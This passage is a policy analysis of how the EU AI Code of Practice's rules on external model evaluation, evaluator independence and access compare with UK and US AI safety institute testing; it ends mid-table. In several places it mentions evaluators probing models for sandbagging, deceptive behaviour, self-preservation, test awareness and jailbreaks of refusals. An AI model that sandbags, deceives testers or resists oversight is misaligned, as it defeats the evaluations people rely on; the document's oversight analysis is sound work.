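NIST's guide has the closest passage to Measure 7.3's five random samples of inputs and outputs, but it is quite different. It recommends documenting the tasks, the results and a "representative subset" of the datasets used. A developer could do this by providing typical test questions without including the model's answers.

The code's version seems designed for a regulator that has to check someone else's tests. The UK institute could read the full output of the evaluations it ran, so it had no reason to ask for samples. The AI Office may have only the signatory's report. Requiring random samples stops the signatory from choosing its most flattering examples. The measure also requires the signatory to provide any full record of a model's actions that is important for understanding a risk.

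Five random samples of a model's attempts can reveal a common fault but will often miss a rare one. If a software error spoiled 20% of attempts, the chance of seeing at least one spoiled attempt among the five would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If it spoiled 5%, the chance would be about 23%. The code requires signatories to supply a "sufficiently large number" of further samples if the AI Office asks for them, which would make rare faults easier to find.

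## How the external assessment rules compare with the institutes' testing

Random samples help the AI Office check a signatory's own evaluations. Appendix 3.5 of the code also requires outside evaluators to test the model before it goes on the market. This evaluation rule looks the most like the institutes' work, since both institutes are best known for testing other organisations' models before release. But the institutes test under agreements between a company and a government, whereas a signatory has to find its own testers.

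### What a signatory has to do

The duty to use outside evaluators applies separately to each systemic risk, during the full assessment that a signatory carries out before release. A model might therefore need outside testing for cyber-attacks but not for biological weapons, and different evaluators can cover different risks. Signatories don't need outside evaluators for the quick automated tests they run during development.

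A signatory can first check whether its model is exempt because it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Besides the limit on benchmark scores, Samwald and colleagues require that the signatory foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, and that it know of no difference between the models, for example in their safeguards, that would materially raise the risk. The signatory must also leave a margin for what it doesn't know about the reference model. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped.

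Small increases in capability could add up under this exemption. It seems that a model that has completed the signatory's full assessment can serve as the reference for the next model, even if no outsider tested it. Suppose a developer has outsiders test one model, then releases five successors, each scoring one point higher than the last on a test of laboratory knowledge. If the developer treats each point as a minor gain, the fifth successor will score five points above the only model outsiders tested. The developer would have to argue each time that the risk had not materially increased, and the AI Office could disagree.

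If the model isn't otherwise exempt, the signatory must look for evaluators. It can rely on the exemption for a failed search only if it has promptly notified any evaluators it identified. Most evaluations need at least 20 business days, so a signatory that first holds a public call for 20 business days would have to start at least eight weeks before release.

An evaluator needs three qualifications:

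- significant expertise in the risk, together with technical skill and experience in evaluating models
- appropriate information security protocols
- an agreement to protect commercially confidential information, if the evaluator needs to see any

The evaluator must also be independent. The code's glossary defines an "independent external" party as a natural or legal person with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. The party must also be free from the signatory's control when it reaches conclusions or makes recommendations, which can be secured, for example, through contractual safeguards and conflict of interest policies.

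The definition doesn't forbid payment. A testing firm that gets 5% of its income from a signatory could probably qualify, and one that gets 80% probably couldn't, but the code gives no threshold.

The evaluators receive the same kinds of access and resources as the signatory's own teams, and the signatory may not store or analyse their test runs without permission. Small and medium-sized companies can ask the AI Office for help finding or supporting evaluators.

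The signatory then reports on the testing in its Model Report. Measure 7.2 requires the signatory to explain whether and how the evaluators' input affected its decision to proceed. Measure 7.4 requires it to include any available reports from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and to explain its choice of evaluator using the qualification criteria. The evaluators can also describe their access and resources directly to the AI Office, which would help if the signatory disagreed with them about whether either was adequate.

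Under Measure 4.1, the signatory, not its evaluators, determines whether the risks are acceptable, and Measure 4.2 allows it to proceed only if they are. It could therefore release a model over its evaluators' objections if it could justify its determination to the AI Office.

### Testing by invitation

The institutes' access began with promises that four developers made at the Bletchley summit, though most of the four were reportedly slow to keep them. On 29 August 2024, four days after the AI Office closed its call for participants in the code, NIST announced agreements that gave the US institute access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, and neither institute gained the power to approve or block a release.

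| | The institutes' testing | Appendix 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Promises and voluntary agreements | A commitment by every signatory, with two exemptions |
| Choice of tester | Company and government agree | The signatory chooses and explains its choice |
| Risks covered | Whatever the institute and company agree to test | Each systemic risk, unless exempt |
| If nobody tests | The developer can release the model | The signatory can release the model, but must justify the absence |
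| Power to block a release | None | None for the evaluator |
| Report to a regulator | Not required | Through the Model Report |

The main similarities between the code's rules and the institutes' testing are that outsiders test models before release and can't block the release. Neither is distinctive to the institutes, since ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 and Claude on the same terms before the UK institute existed. Article 55 of the AI Act also makes the developer responsible for managing its model's risks, so an evaluator's veto would have been hard to fit into the code.

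The institutes could still have influenced the duty by showing the weaknesses of a voluntary system. A drafter who had watched developers promise access and then delay it would have had good reason to want a firmer commitment. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create both the Bletchley summit and the UK institute, was well placed to draw that lesson. But this would be influence from the institutes' experience, not the transfer of a method. Researchers such as Anderljung and colleagues had also called for outside scrutiny on terms that developers didn't fully control, without needing Bletchley as an example.

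The procedure for finding evaluators looks less like the institutes' practice. A public call makes sense if there are many possible testers and the signatory doesn't know who is available, but a signatory wouldn't need to advertise for 20 business days to find the UK institute. The exemption for a failed search also suggests that the drafters were worried about a shortage of private testers, because a handful of government institutes could not have served every signatory. They expected the chapter to cover 5 to 15 companies, including European ones with no existing agreement with either institute.

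### Whether an institute counts as independent

If a signatory's only outside tester is the UK institute, it isn't obvious that the signatory has met Appendix 3.5.

On the most natural reading of the definition, an institute qualifies. Taxpayers fund it, developers don't manage it, and an agreement can leave it free to reach its own conclusions. It has the expertise and is used to handling confidential information. It relies on a developer's goodwill for access, but every other evaluator does too, and counting that as operational dependence would disqualify them all.

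CAISI would also meet the definition as written, though it is a slightly harder case. Its duty to guard against burdensome regulation of American technologies might make it seem too close to American developers' interests. But the definition concerns dependence on the signatory and control by it, and doesn't mention a government's interest in the success of its own industry.

The phrase "natural or legal person" in the Safety and Security chapter could be read to exclude both institutes. The code's Transparency chapter, in the copy published by Zacherl, says that a "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" can become the provider of a modified model. A strict lawyer could argue that public authorities were deliberately left out of the Safety and Security chapter. The argument is weak, because different drafters wrote the Transparency chapter and governments routinely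 enter into contracts as legal persons. The Safety and Security chapter is also meant to be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and excluding some of the most experienced testers would fit poorly with that purpose.

Measure 1.1 is ambiguous about whether governments can act as independent external evaluators. It requires a signatory to describe how input from "external actors, including governments" influences its decisions to proceed with a model, "other than as the result of independent external evaluations". This could mean that governments and evaluators are separate categories, or that governments sometimes take part in evaluations, since the exception would otherwise be unnecessary.

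Neither reading is certain. Private evaluators are external actors too, so the exception would be necessary even if no government ever tested a model. The measure shows that the drafters expected governments to influence some release decisions in ways other than testing models. For example, a security agency might warn a company about a threat without having evaluated the model. But the measure doesn't settle whether a government body can be an evaluator.

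The first draft, from November 2024, suggests that independent evaluators could include public bodies. According to The Decoder, it called for independent expert testing before deployment "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators". The final version of Appendix 3.5 does not give the AI Office or anyone else as an example of an evaluator.

The AI Office was still working on what independence requires almost a year after the code came out. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June 2026, invited experts to an online workshop, planned for 15 July, on the independence and qualifications that "organisations external to GPAI model providers" should have in order to evaluate models under the code. "Organisations" could include an institute, a company or a charity. The Commission's earlier questions and answers on the final code hadn't dealt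 with the subject. The AI Office has since reported on the workshop in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

The July 2026 regulation has a rule on recent contracts between developers and the Commission's own experts. The rule doesn't apply to the evaluators a signatory chooses under Appendix 3.5, but the AI Office could use it as a guide for them. It would then have to decide whether an institute's testing agreement with a developer was a conflict of interest or simply how an outsider gets access.

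### What the answer implies about the drafters

If the institutes count as independent assessors, Anthropic and OpenAI could meet part of the duty by continuing tests they had already agreed to, which would have appealed to a drafter who wanted the leading companies to sign. This is only weak evidence that institute practice shaped the code, because almost any general definition of independence from a developer would include a government institute, even if its author had never heard of one. If drafters with the institutes in mind had a 90% chance of writing a definition that included them, and other drafters a 75% chance, the likelihood ratio would be 1.2, no better than for a generic match.

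If Appendix 3.5 does exclude government testers, that would be more informative. Rajkumar and Zacherl had both worked at the UK institute or helped set it up, so the drafters are unlikely to have simply forgotten about government testers. They would probably have considered the institutes' model and deliberately chosen a different one, which would be evidence against the institutes' practice having shaped this provision.

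The drafters may also have had practical reasons to leave the institutes unnamed while allowing them to qualify. If the code had named the UK and US institutes as standard evaluators, a European company's easiest way to comply would have depended on a foreign government's cooperation. The drafters weren't against naming such bodies, since Measure 2.1 names the International Network, but there the AI Office has to endorse the Network first. In the statement that Zacherl reproduces, they also urge the AI Office to seek "close collaboration with other jurisdictions", while being careful about trade secrets and security. Through such collaboration, governments could share findings without any signatory appointing an institute.

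The more plausible reading is that an institute can qualify as an external evaluator, but the drafters designed the procedure mainly for private evaluators. On that reading, the institutes' work is a precedent for outside testing but does not closely match the code's rules for arranging it.

Whether an institute counts as an external evaluator also affects the exemption for signatories that can't find one. If institutes count, a signatory that hasn't approached one will struggle to claim that it made a serious effort to find an evaluator. Institutes have no duty to test anyone's model, so one could decline, and the signatory could then rely on the exemption. If institutes don't count, a signatory whose model has been tested by two governments would still need a private evaluator or proof that it couldn't find one.

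### Who tested models in 2025

Some signatories used the UK and US institutes as outside testers soon after the code was published. The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' testing of their 2025 models with the requirements in Appendices 3.4 and 3.5. Four of the eight had signed the Safety and Security chapter.

| Signatory and model | Government testers named | Other outside testers |
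|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK institute | Apollo Research |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | UK institute and CAISI | SecureBio, Pattern Labs, METR, Apollo Research, Gray Swan, FAR.AI and Microsoft |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Civil society and commercial organisations, not named |
| xAI, Grok 4 | None | Not named |

Of the models compared, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 came out after the AI Act's obligations began to apply. Both were released during the AI Office's lenient first year, so the comparison shows what companies did while they were adjusting to the code.

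The testing of GPT-5 shows why a signatory might want both kinds of tester. The two institutes examined its cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and its safeguards. METR and Apollo Research looked at risks closer to loss of control, such as the model spreading without authorisation or acting deceptively. A signatory relying only on the institutes' tests would have had no outside evaluation for loss of control, one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. None of the listed tests clearly covers harmful manipulation, another of the four, although Microsoft's team covered "psychosocial harms".

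For Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, the UK institute tested for signs of misalignment, such as self-preservation and awareness of being tested. It checked its findings by changing key features of the test environment to see what difference they made. The institute therefore covered different risks for different companies. Under Appendix 3.5, external assessment should cover each systemic risk unless an exemption applies, so a signatory can't assume that testing by an institute satisfies the whole duty.

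Private testers raise harder questions about independence than the institutes do. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so Microsoft's red team would have trouble qualifying as independent of OpenAI. Google DeepMind pays its external evaluators. They give the company their analyses and raw data, and its own experts then rate the severity of the harms and write the reports. This lets the company control how severe the findings appear, though it doesn't show that the evaluators depend on Google.

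Developers also keep some control over publication. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic let evaluators publish after a review in which it could redact material, while OpenAI's testers worked under non-disclosure agreements before release and needed the company's approval to publish their findings from that period. OpenAI also had the final say on what went into its system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its testing. METR did publish its full report on OpenAI's GPT-5. Under Measure 7.4, evaluators should keep control over publishing their findings, subject to existing confidentiality obligations. Removing trade secrets is compatible with that measure, but blocking an unfavourable result would be much harder to defend.

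Government testing also takes place outside the code and the two institutes. Z.ai, a Chinese developer that isn't on the European Commission's list of signatories, said it had worked with an academy under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology to evaluate general safety issues. Developers in different countries evidently have their own reasons to work with governments, such as access to specialists or good relations with officials.

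These examples can't be evidence of what shaped the code, since the text was final before the two newer models came out. They are also poor evidence that the code changed anything, because Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to government testing in 2024 and could well have continued without the code.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now ask signatories how they have carried out the duty. Since 2 August 2026, its powers over general-purpose models have included requesting technical documentation, running its own evaluations, demanding corrective steps and imposing fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

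The Commission sent its first formal requests for information the same month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set of requests covered safety, security, monitoring after release and "independent external model evaluations". The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which seems more likely because the 29th was a Saturday.

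Each request must warn the company that it could be fined for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company that counted an institute's test towards Appendix 3.5 would have to be able to justify doing so, and one that claimed it couldn't find an evaluator would need a record of its search.

The signatories could also agree on a common interpretation in their Signatory Taskforce. According to the European Commission, they set it up to help them apply the code consistently, and the AI Office chairs it. If the taskforce decided that government institutes qualify, compliance would be simpler for companies that already work with them. But that decision would be weak evidence of what the drafters intended, because the AI Office and the signatories could adopt a convenient reading in 2026 that nobody had considered in 2025.

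## How the evaluator access rules compare with what the institutes received

An outside evaluator who qualifies under Appendix 3.5 still needs access to the model and time to use it. By the end of 2024, the UK and US institutes had jointly tested two unreleased models and explained in print what such short tests could miss. The code's access terms address several of the same problems. They also include deeper kinds of access than the institutes are publicly known to have had.

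### Access before release

Appendix 3.4 covers access to the model, information about it, time, and other resources. Samwald and colleagues wrote these terms for all "model evaluation teams", including a signatory's own staff. Appendix 3.5 extends them to outside evaluators.

Apart from ordinary prompts and outputs, Appendix 3.4 lists five kinds of access, and Charnock and colleagues review what evaluators can do with them.

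| Kind of access | What it can help a tester find |
|---|---|
| Chains of thought | Whether a poor result came from lack of ability, a refusal or deliberate failure |
| Version with the fewest safety mitigations | What the model could do for someone who had got past its safeguards |
| Logits | How likely the model is to give an answer, without sampling it many times |
| Activations | Internal signs of dishonesty or sandbagging |
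| Gradients | Weaknesses that ordinary prompts miss but an attack guided by the model's internals can reach |

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of naming the right chemical in answer to a dangerous question. A tester who collects 10 answers has only about a 10% chance of seeing the name (1 − 0.99¹⁰). With logits, the tester could work out the 1% from a single query, at least if the name is short enough for the model to produce in one step.

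The drafters limited this access in several ways besides the qualifier "as appropriate". Signatories don't have to build a helpful-only version if they don't already have one. They must consider the security risks of deeper access. Charnock and colleagues note, for example, that a tester who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to work out the model's size. Evaluators who could read an unreleased model's parameters may also have to pass a background check.

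The information includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), relevant training data, test sets and past evaluation results. The system prompt can help evaluators tell whether a model doesn't know an answer or is following an instruction not to give it. Training data can indicate which dangerous abilities the model may have learned. Evaluators can check their own findings against past results, but developers don't always share those results. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal ones.

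Evaluators should also have time to design or adapt their tests, debug and run them, and analyse the results. The 20 business days are an example, not a fixed minimum, and a new method might need longer. The other resources include staff, engineering support, and enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs.

### Access after release

Under Measure 3.5, signatories must also give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access after release, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The access covers the version on the market that is most capable with respect to the risk in question, the matching version with the fewest safety mitigations, and both versions' chains of thought where available. It doesn't include logits, activations or gradients, so it is shallower than the access in Appendix 3.4. But the requirement to provide the listed access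 is firmer, because "as appropriate" applies only to the method of providing it, such as an API or a visit to the developer's premises.

The rules on test data also change after release. A signatory may then study evaluators' results to assess and reduce systemic risk without the evaluators' permission, but it still needs their permission to train its models on the test inputs or outputs.

To be protected from retaliation, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, use their access for activities that seriously endanger the public, or threaten anyone with their findings. They must also follow the signatory's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

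That procedure can't let the signatory delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, after it learns of the findings. A longer delay is possible when "exceptionally necessary", for example if publication would materially increase the risk. This exception could matter most for the worst findings. If an evaluator found a reliable way to get a model's help with a weapon, the public would have a strong interest in knowing about it, but a company could most easily justify withholding that kind of finding.

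The 30-day limit appears only in Measure 3.5. It doesn't clearly protect an evaluator who tested the model before release under a non-disclosure agreement.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The two institutes published a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024, four weeks after the model's release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The report describes tests of four subjects: biology, cyber-attacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. A second joint report, published in December, covers the first three subjects for OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

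The institutes ran separate tests but compared methods and findings. For each model, staff used practice tasks to adjust their prompts and software, ran the full tests, and shared initial findings with the developer before release. In many tests, the model worked as an agent with tools such as a command line.

Both reports include hacking challenges, in which the model must find a string of text hidden in a computer system. The percentages below are the share of challenges a model solved at least once in ten attempts, with the best comparison model's score in brackets.

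| Challenges | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US institute, 40 public challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK institute, technical non-expert level | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| UK institute, cybersecurity apprentice level | 36% (29%) | 46% (46%) |

Neither model did much better than its predecessors or rivals on these challenges. UK staff also gave Claude hints on a few tasks to see how much human help it needed to finish them. This kind of testing takes longer than running an automated test.

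Tools made a larger difference in biology. Without them, Claude did significantly worse than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. After US staff gave it suitable software and fixed the errors it kept making, it did slightly better than the experts. An evaluator without the time to do that would have concluded that Claude was worse than the experts. The UK institute chose not to publish its own biology findings.

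On machine learning tasks, Claude averaged 57% on a scale where 100% was the best human result, but this wasn't a statistically significant improvement on the older version. The safeguard tests measured how well its refusals withstood jailbreaks. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a commentary by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, describes the biology and safeguard results as revealing "significant shortcomings".

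The machine learning tasks also show why the code mentions parallel runs. The US institute gave each model five attempts at each of the nine tasks, and most attempts finished within four hours. If every attempt took four hours and they ran one after another, testing a single model would take 180 hours, or seven and a half days.

The institutes received an early version of o1 without the full set of safety mitigations, and it had trouble using tools and formatting its output. Staff changed their software to help it recover from errors and reran the full tests, but warned that a version better at using tools might score higher. This makes it hard to tell how much of o1's lower score on the easier British challenges was due to these faults rather than its ability.

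Both reports describe a "limited period of access" without giving its length. The Claude report gives 22 October as the release date but also describes the tested version as "released on October 10". If the institutes received the model on 10 October, they had at most 12 days, but that is only a guess.

In both reports, the institutes say that their results don't show whether a model is safe to release, and that users will probably find ways to get more capability from it. They write that clearer conclusions would need longer tests, more resources, more agent setups, and monitoring of the model in realistic use after release.

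The capability tests needed only prompts, outputs and software tools. In the Claude report, the institutes say they received a written chain of thought as part of each step. They leave this out of a nearly identical description in the o1 report. One would expect this omission if OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning from them, but it doesn't prove that they couldn't see it.

### What the institutes wanted

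British officials had backed outside testing in general terms before the UK institute existed. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published on 27 October 2023, sets out nine kinds of safety practice that AI companies could adopt. It recommends independent evaluation to verify companies' claims and covers procedures for reporting vulnerabilities.

The paper is weak evidence that the code's terms originated in Britain, because the government presented it as a collection of ideas from companies, researchers and civil society, not as policy. In the US, a response to NIST from IAPS (2024), a policy research institute, similarly recommended giving outside evaluators sufficient access, independence, expertise and resources.

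Turning the principle into access took longer. According to a UK government policy paper, governments at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 planned to develop best practices and "work towards shared methodologies on testing". Almost six months later, Politico reported delays in giving the UK institute access.

Access had improved by the summer. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying the company had worked with the UK institute on a pre-deployment test of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024.

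That access may not have been deep. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on an online forum, argues that the UK institute probably had only "maximally shallow access", because Anthropic would have mentioned anything better and it described its techniques for getting the model to answer without refusing as internal. This is an inference from what Anthropic didn't say, so it is fairly weak evidence.

The UK AI Safety Institute's October 2024 paper describes testers fine-tuning models, which required more than the ability to send prompts. The testers also tried to break safeguards, which suggests that they didn't always have a version of the model without refusals.

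The institute described rigorous testing on "tight timelines" as a key challenge, particularly before release. It expected its lightest tier of testing to take one to two weeks, including the report. The standard tests would take another one to two weeks, and the most intensive could take several weeks.

### Copying, correction or research proposals

The institutes' published work could have led the drafters to 20 business days. If the UK institute's light and standard tiers each took two weeks, they would total 20 business days. But the same tiers could take as little as two weeks, and the most intensive one would take longer. The drafters also chose 20 business days for the public call for evaluators, which has nothing to do with how long a test takes, so the figure may just have been a convenient round number.

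The time and resource terms look more like a correction of the limits the institutes faced than a copy of the access they received. In the joint reports, the institutes asked for longer tests, more resources and monitoring after release, all of which have counterparts in Appendix 3.4 or Measure 3.5. The second round of o1 tests also shows why evaluators need repeat runs and engineering support. But Zacherl or Rajkumar could have known about such problems without reading the reports.

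But any experienced tester would have made similar requests, and Anderljung and colleagues had asked for resources and a much longer testing period in 2023. If the time clause was already in the draft of 14 November 2024, neither joint report can be its published source, though the UK institute's October paper could be. The match is therefore only slightly better evidence of institute influence than a generic match would be. Even if the institutes did influence the rules, the drafters would have learned from the institutes' difficulties without adopting one of their methods.

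The rules on access to model internals are harder to trace to the institutes. Charnock and colleagues write that outside evaluators have not tried white-box access, which includes activations and gradients, on closed models. If they are right, those rules could not have been based on an institute's arrangement with a leading company. The research literature is a more likely source, because Bucknall and Trager had already named all three of the internals in Appendix 3.4.

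The list could also have come from company practice. A developer's own staff can already work with gradients and activations, and Appendix 3.4 applies to them too. The drafters could have written the list for internal teams, using what developers told them, and then extended it to outsiders with a cross-reference. The research papers still seem the likelier source, because they list the same items specifically for outside testers. But the cross-reference makes company practice more plausible than it would be from the list alone.

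Fine-tuning doesn't help show whether the access rules came from the institutes or the research papers. Appendix 3.2 lists it as a way to elicit a model's abilities, but Appendix 3.4 doesn't include it among the forms of access for evaluators. The UK institute used fine-tuning, and Bucknall and Trager gave it its own category, so the drafters weren't closely following either source.

The request for chains of thought could have come from anyone who had tested a reasoning model such as o1. If the institutes could not see o1's chains of thought, their experience would have been another argument for including the request in the code.

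The code's rules on access after release are closer to the safe harbour proposals and NIST's guidance than to anything in the joint tests. The institutes' agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did cover testing after release, but an agreement between a government and a company is very different from free access for several evaluators who applied under published criteria.

### How much access is "appropriate"

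In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access to make "appropriate" more concrete, and matched them to standards in the code.

| Standard in the code | Access to the model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Outputs, chains of thought, a helpful-only version and the ability to switch off safety filters | At least 20 business days |
| State of the art | Also fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, and the probabilities behind its answers | At least 20 business days |
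| More innovative | Also full access to activations, gradients and logits | More than 20 business days |

They treat the first level as the minimum under the code, partly because of Measure 3.5. They argue that if signatories must provide a helpful-only version and chains of thought after release, providing them before release should carry similar security risks and costs. A company might reply that leaks about an unreleased model are more damaging, but the argument seems sound for a model only weeks from release.

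On this reading, the internals that Appendix 3.4 names belong to the third level, beyond the state of the art, and a signatory could meet the minimum without providing any of them. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer the second level, and suggest it for models much more capable than their predecessors.

Their reading is unofficial. They relied on public information about what companies provide and acknowledge that people can disagree about what the code requires. One of them, Stephen Casper, also led the 2024 paper on the limits of black-box access. Their levels are therefore closer to the research community's view of the code than to a neutral test of where its terms came from.

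Practice in 2025 often fell short of even the first level. The table below shows the longest known testing period for each model and the depth of access given in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The companies themselves reported some of the access information. The testing period for Claude comes from Charnock and colleagues.

| Signatory and model | Deepest access reported | Longest period | In business days |
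|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | API access, depth not stated | About a week or less | About 5 or fewer |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model | Over 2 weeks, up to 3 | 11–15 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | API with safety filters off | Over 3 weeks, up to 5 | 16–25 |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Helpful-only or base model | Over 5 weeks | More than 25 |

The UK institute was among the evaluators that had about a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released after the code came out. So the code hadn't yet led to longer tests for one of the institutes whose difficulties it seems to address.

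Charnock and colleagues write that no leading company appears to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. xAI's answer to the Future of Life Institute contradicts this, but that answer is hard to check because the company didn't name its evaluators.

The institutes did receive more information about safeguards. According to company accounts from 2025 cited by Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave them several versions of the classifiers that block harmful requests and answers, along with details such as the design of the safeguards and known vulnerabilities. Appendix 3.4 doesn't list such details among the information for evaluators, although they would help anyone testing safeguards under Appendix 3.3.

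Longer testing has a drawback for evaluators as well as developers. A company that allows 20 business days for testing before release may have to provide an earlier version of the model, which could differ from the one it releases, as the institutes found with o1. OpenAI addressed this for GPT-5 by giving outside testers both early versions and the final release candidates.

Measure 7.3 requires a signatory to describe the access and resources its evaluators received, so calling the access a "limited period" isn't enough. If the signatory gave the UK institute one week with its next model, the AI Office could ask why that was appropriate when the code's example is four weeks.

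## What the successive drafts and the consultation record show

In December 2024, the drafters asked signatories to give evaluators "enough time" without saying how much. In March 2025, they added 20 business days as an example. The drafts show roughly when each rule entered the code, and some rules are older than the institute documents they resemble.

*Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) has a box after most sections explaining what the drafters changed and why, and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* does much the same. These boxes are the most direct public evidence of the drafters' reasons. In most of the second draft's boxes, the drafters credit feedback from participants, and in none do they credit an institute with a change.

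### Rigour and elicitation

After the first draft, participants asked what terms such as "scientific rigour" and "state-of-the-art model evaluations" meant. According to the second draft, most changes to its evaluation rules (Commitment 10) responded to such questions.

The drafters now defined rigour as internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. A portable evaluation is one that other researchers can easily run themselves, and the drafters suggested building on open-source evaluation standards as one way to achieve this. The UK institute had released Inspect for much the same purpose seven months earlier, but the drafters didn't name it. The final Appendix 3.1 doesn't require portability, which was the quality that best fitted an institute's tool.

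The standards in Commitment 10 came from academic research. A method counted as state of the art if most AI safety researchers would accept it as one of the best available. For the most severe risks, the drafters wanted key results reviewed as thoroughly as a paper submitted to a major machine learning conference. This fits the shared-experts explanation better than transfer, because the drafters appealed to the judgement of a research field much larger than the institute staff who belonged to it.

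The drafters also proposed numerical targets. For the highest risk tier, 80% of evaluations were to be state of the art, and half of them were to be reproduced. Engineering time spent on elicitation for that tier was to reach 75% of the time spent on the company's largest non-safety project. None of the institute documents compared above contains these figures, which are so unusual that finding them in an earlier institute document would have been good evidence of borrowing. The drafters removed all the targets in the third draft, explaining in the measure on monitoring that such targets were inflexible and easy to game. LexisNexis (2025), a legal publisher, described that draft as a shift from prescriptive rules to "results-focused expectations".

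The second draft, from December 2024, already listed seven of the eight evaluation methods in the final Measure 3.2, including the odd "proxy evaluations for classified materials". It left out only task-based evaluations, and that omission weakens one of the matches with UK practice. The final list starts with the same two methods as the UK institute's October 2024 paper, and task-based evaluations are the second. The paper had been out for eight weeks by the time of the second draft, so if the drafters had been working from it, they would probably have included both methods.

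Another detail, however, slightly suggests UK influence. The final Measure 3.2 doesn't mention AI agents, but in December the drafters gave "agentic evaluations" as an example of the more thorough tests that could follow lighter ones. The UK institute had described a similar progression from light to intensive testing.

Most of the elicitation rule was also in place by December. Signatories had to match the abilities of likely attackers and try to reduce the risk of sandbagging. They also had to give evaluators the engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that lowered a model's score. The drafters suggested using "base models or helpful-only models", pairing the term from the 2023 papers with the one practitioners prefer. They had therefore heard from someone with practical experience by the end of 2024, but the wording doesn't show whether that person worked at an institute.

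### Institute documents that came too late

The closest match in wording between the evaluation rules and an institute document was the phrase "elicitation capabilities". The drafters wrote on 19 December 2024 that evaluations should match "the realistic elicitation capabilities of potential misuse actors". NIST applied the phrase to attackers in an appendix that it published later, on 15 January 2025, so the appendix can't be the drafters' published source.

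NIST is also unlikely to have taken the phrase from the code, because it would have had only 27 days to do so, including the Christmas holidays. Specialists were probably already using the phrase. Someone at the US institute could have shown the drafters an unpublished version of the appendix, but there is no public evidence of such contact.

The same problem affects several other matches.

| Rule in the code | In a draft by | Closest institute document | Early enough? |
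|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation that matches misuse actors | 19 December 2024 | NIST's chemical and biological appendix, 15 January 2025 | No |
| Less testing for models similar to existing ones | 19 December 2024 | The same appendix | No |
| Safe harbour for outside assessors | 19 December 2024 | Second draft of NIST's guide, 15 January 2025 | No |
| Safety margin | 19 December 2024 | Second draft of NIST's guide | No |
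| Risk modelling and "pathways to harm" | 19 December 2024 | UK institute's paper, 24 October 2024 | Yes |
| Long, parallel and repeated test runs | 19 December 2024 | Joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 19 November 2024 | Yes |
| 20 business days for testing | 11 March 2025 | UK institute's paper and the joint reports | Yes |
| Example of when a model is stable | 11 March 2025 | Joint report on o1, December 2024 | Yes |

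NIST had published a first draft of its guide in July 2024. If that draft already included the advice on safe harbours and safety margins, the advice came early enough to influence the code. The two appendices were new in January 2025, so the earlier date doesn't apply to the first two matches.

The dates leave little reason to see NIST's guide as a likely source of the promise not to retaliate against evaluators. In December, the drafters were already calling it a "safe harbour regime", the term Longpre and colleagues had used earlier in 2024. One part of the final Measure 3.5 could still have come from NIST. The code's second draft gave outside assessors access to "deployed models" after release but didn't mention versions with fewer safeguards. NIST suggested such versions in January, and the final text includes them. But Anderljung and colleagues had asked for the same thing in 2023.

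The best remaining match in wording is with a UK institute paper from October 2024, which described mapping "pathways to harm" through risk modelling. Eight weeks later, the drafters told signatories to use risk modelling to identify the pathways by which a model could cause a systemic risk, and to design evaluations around "the pathways to harm". The phrase appears again in the third draft, but the final definition mentions only "pathways", so its wording is further from the UK paper's.

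The drafters explained this part of the code differently. In the second draft, they wrote that their main goal in the sections on identifying, analysing and evaluating risk was to align with existing risk management standards. Pathways from a hazard to a harm are a common subject in risk management. The phrase is still modest evidence that someone had read the UK paper or worked with the people who wrote it, but it concerns how signatories plan their tests more than how they run them.

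### External assessment and the pressure from both sides

The drafters changed the duty to use outside assessors in every round.

| Text | Outside assessment before release | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | "Sufficient independent expert testing" | For example, the AI Office and third-party evaluators |
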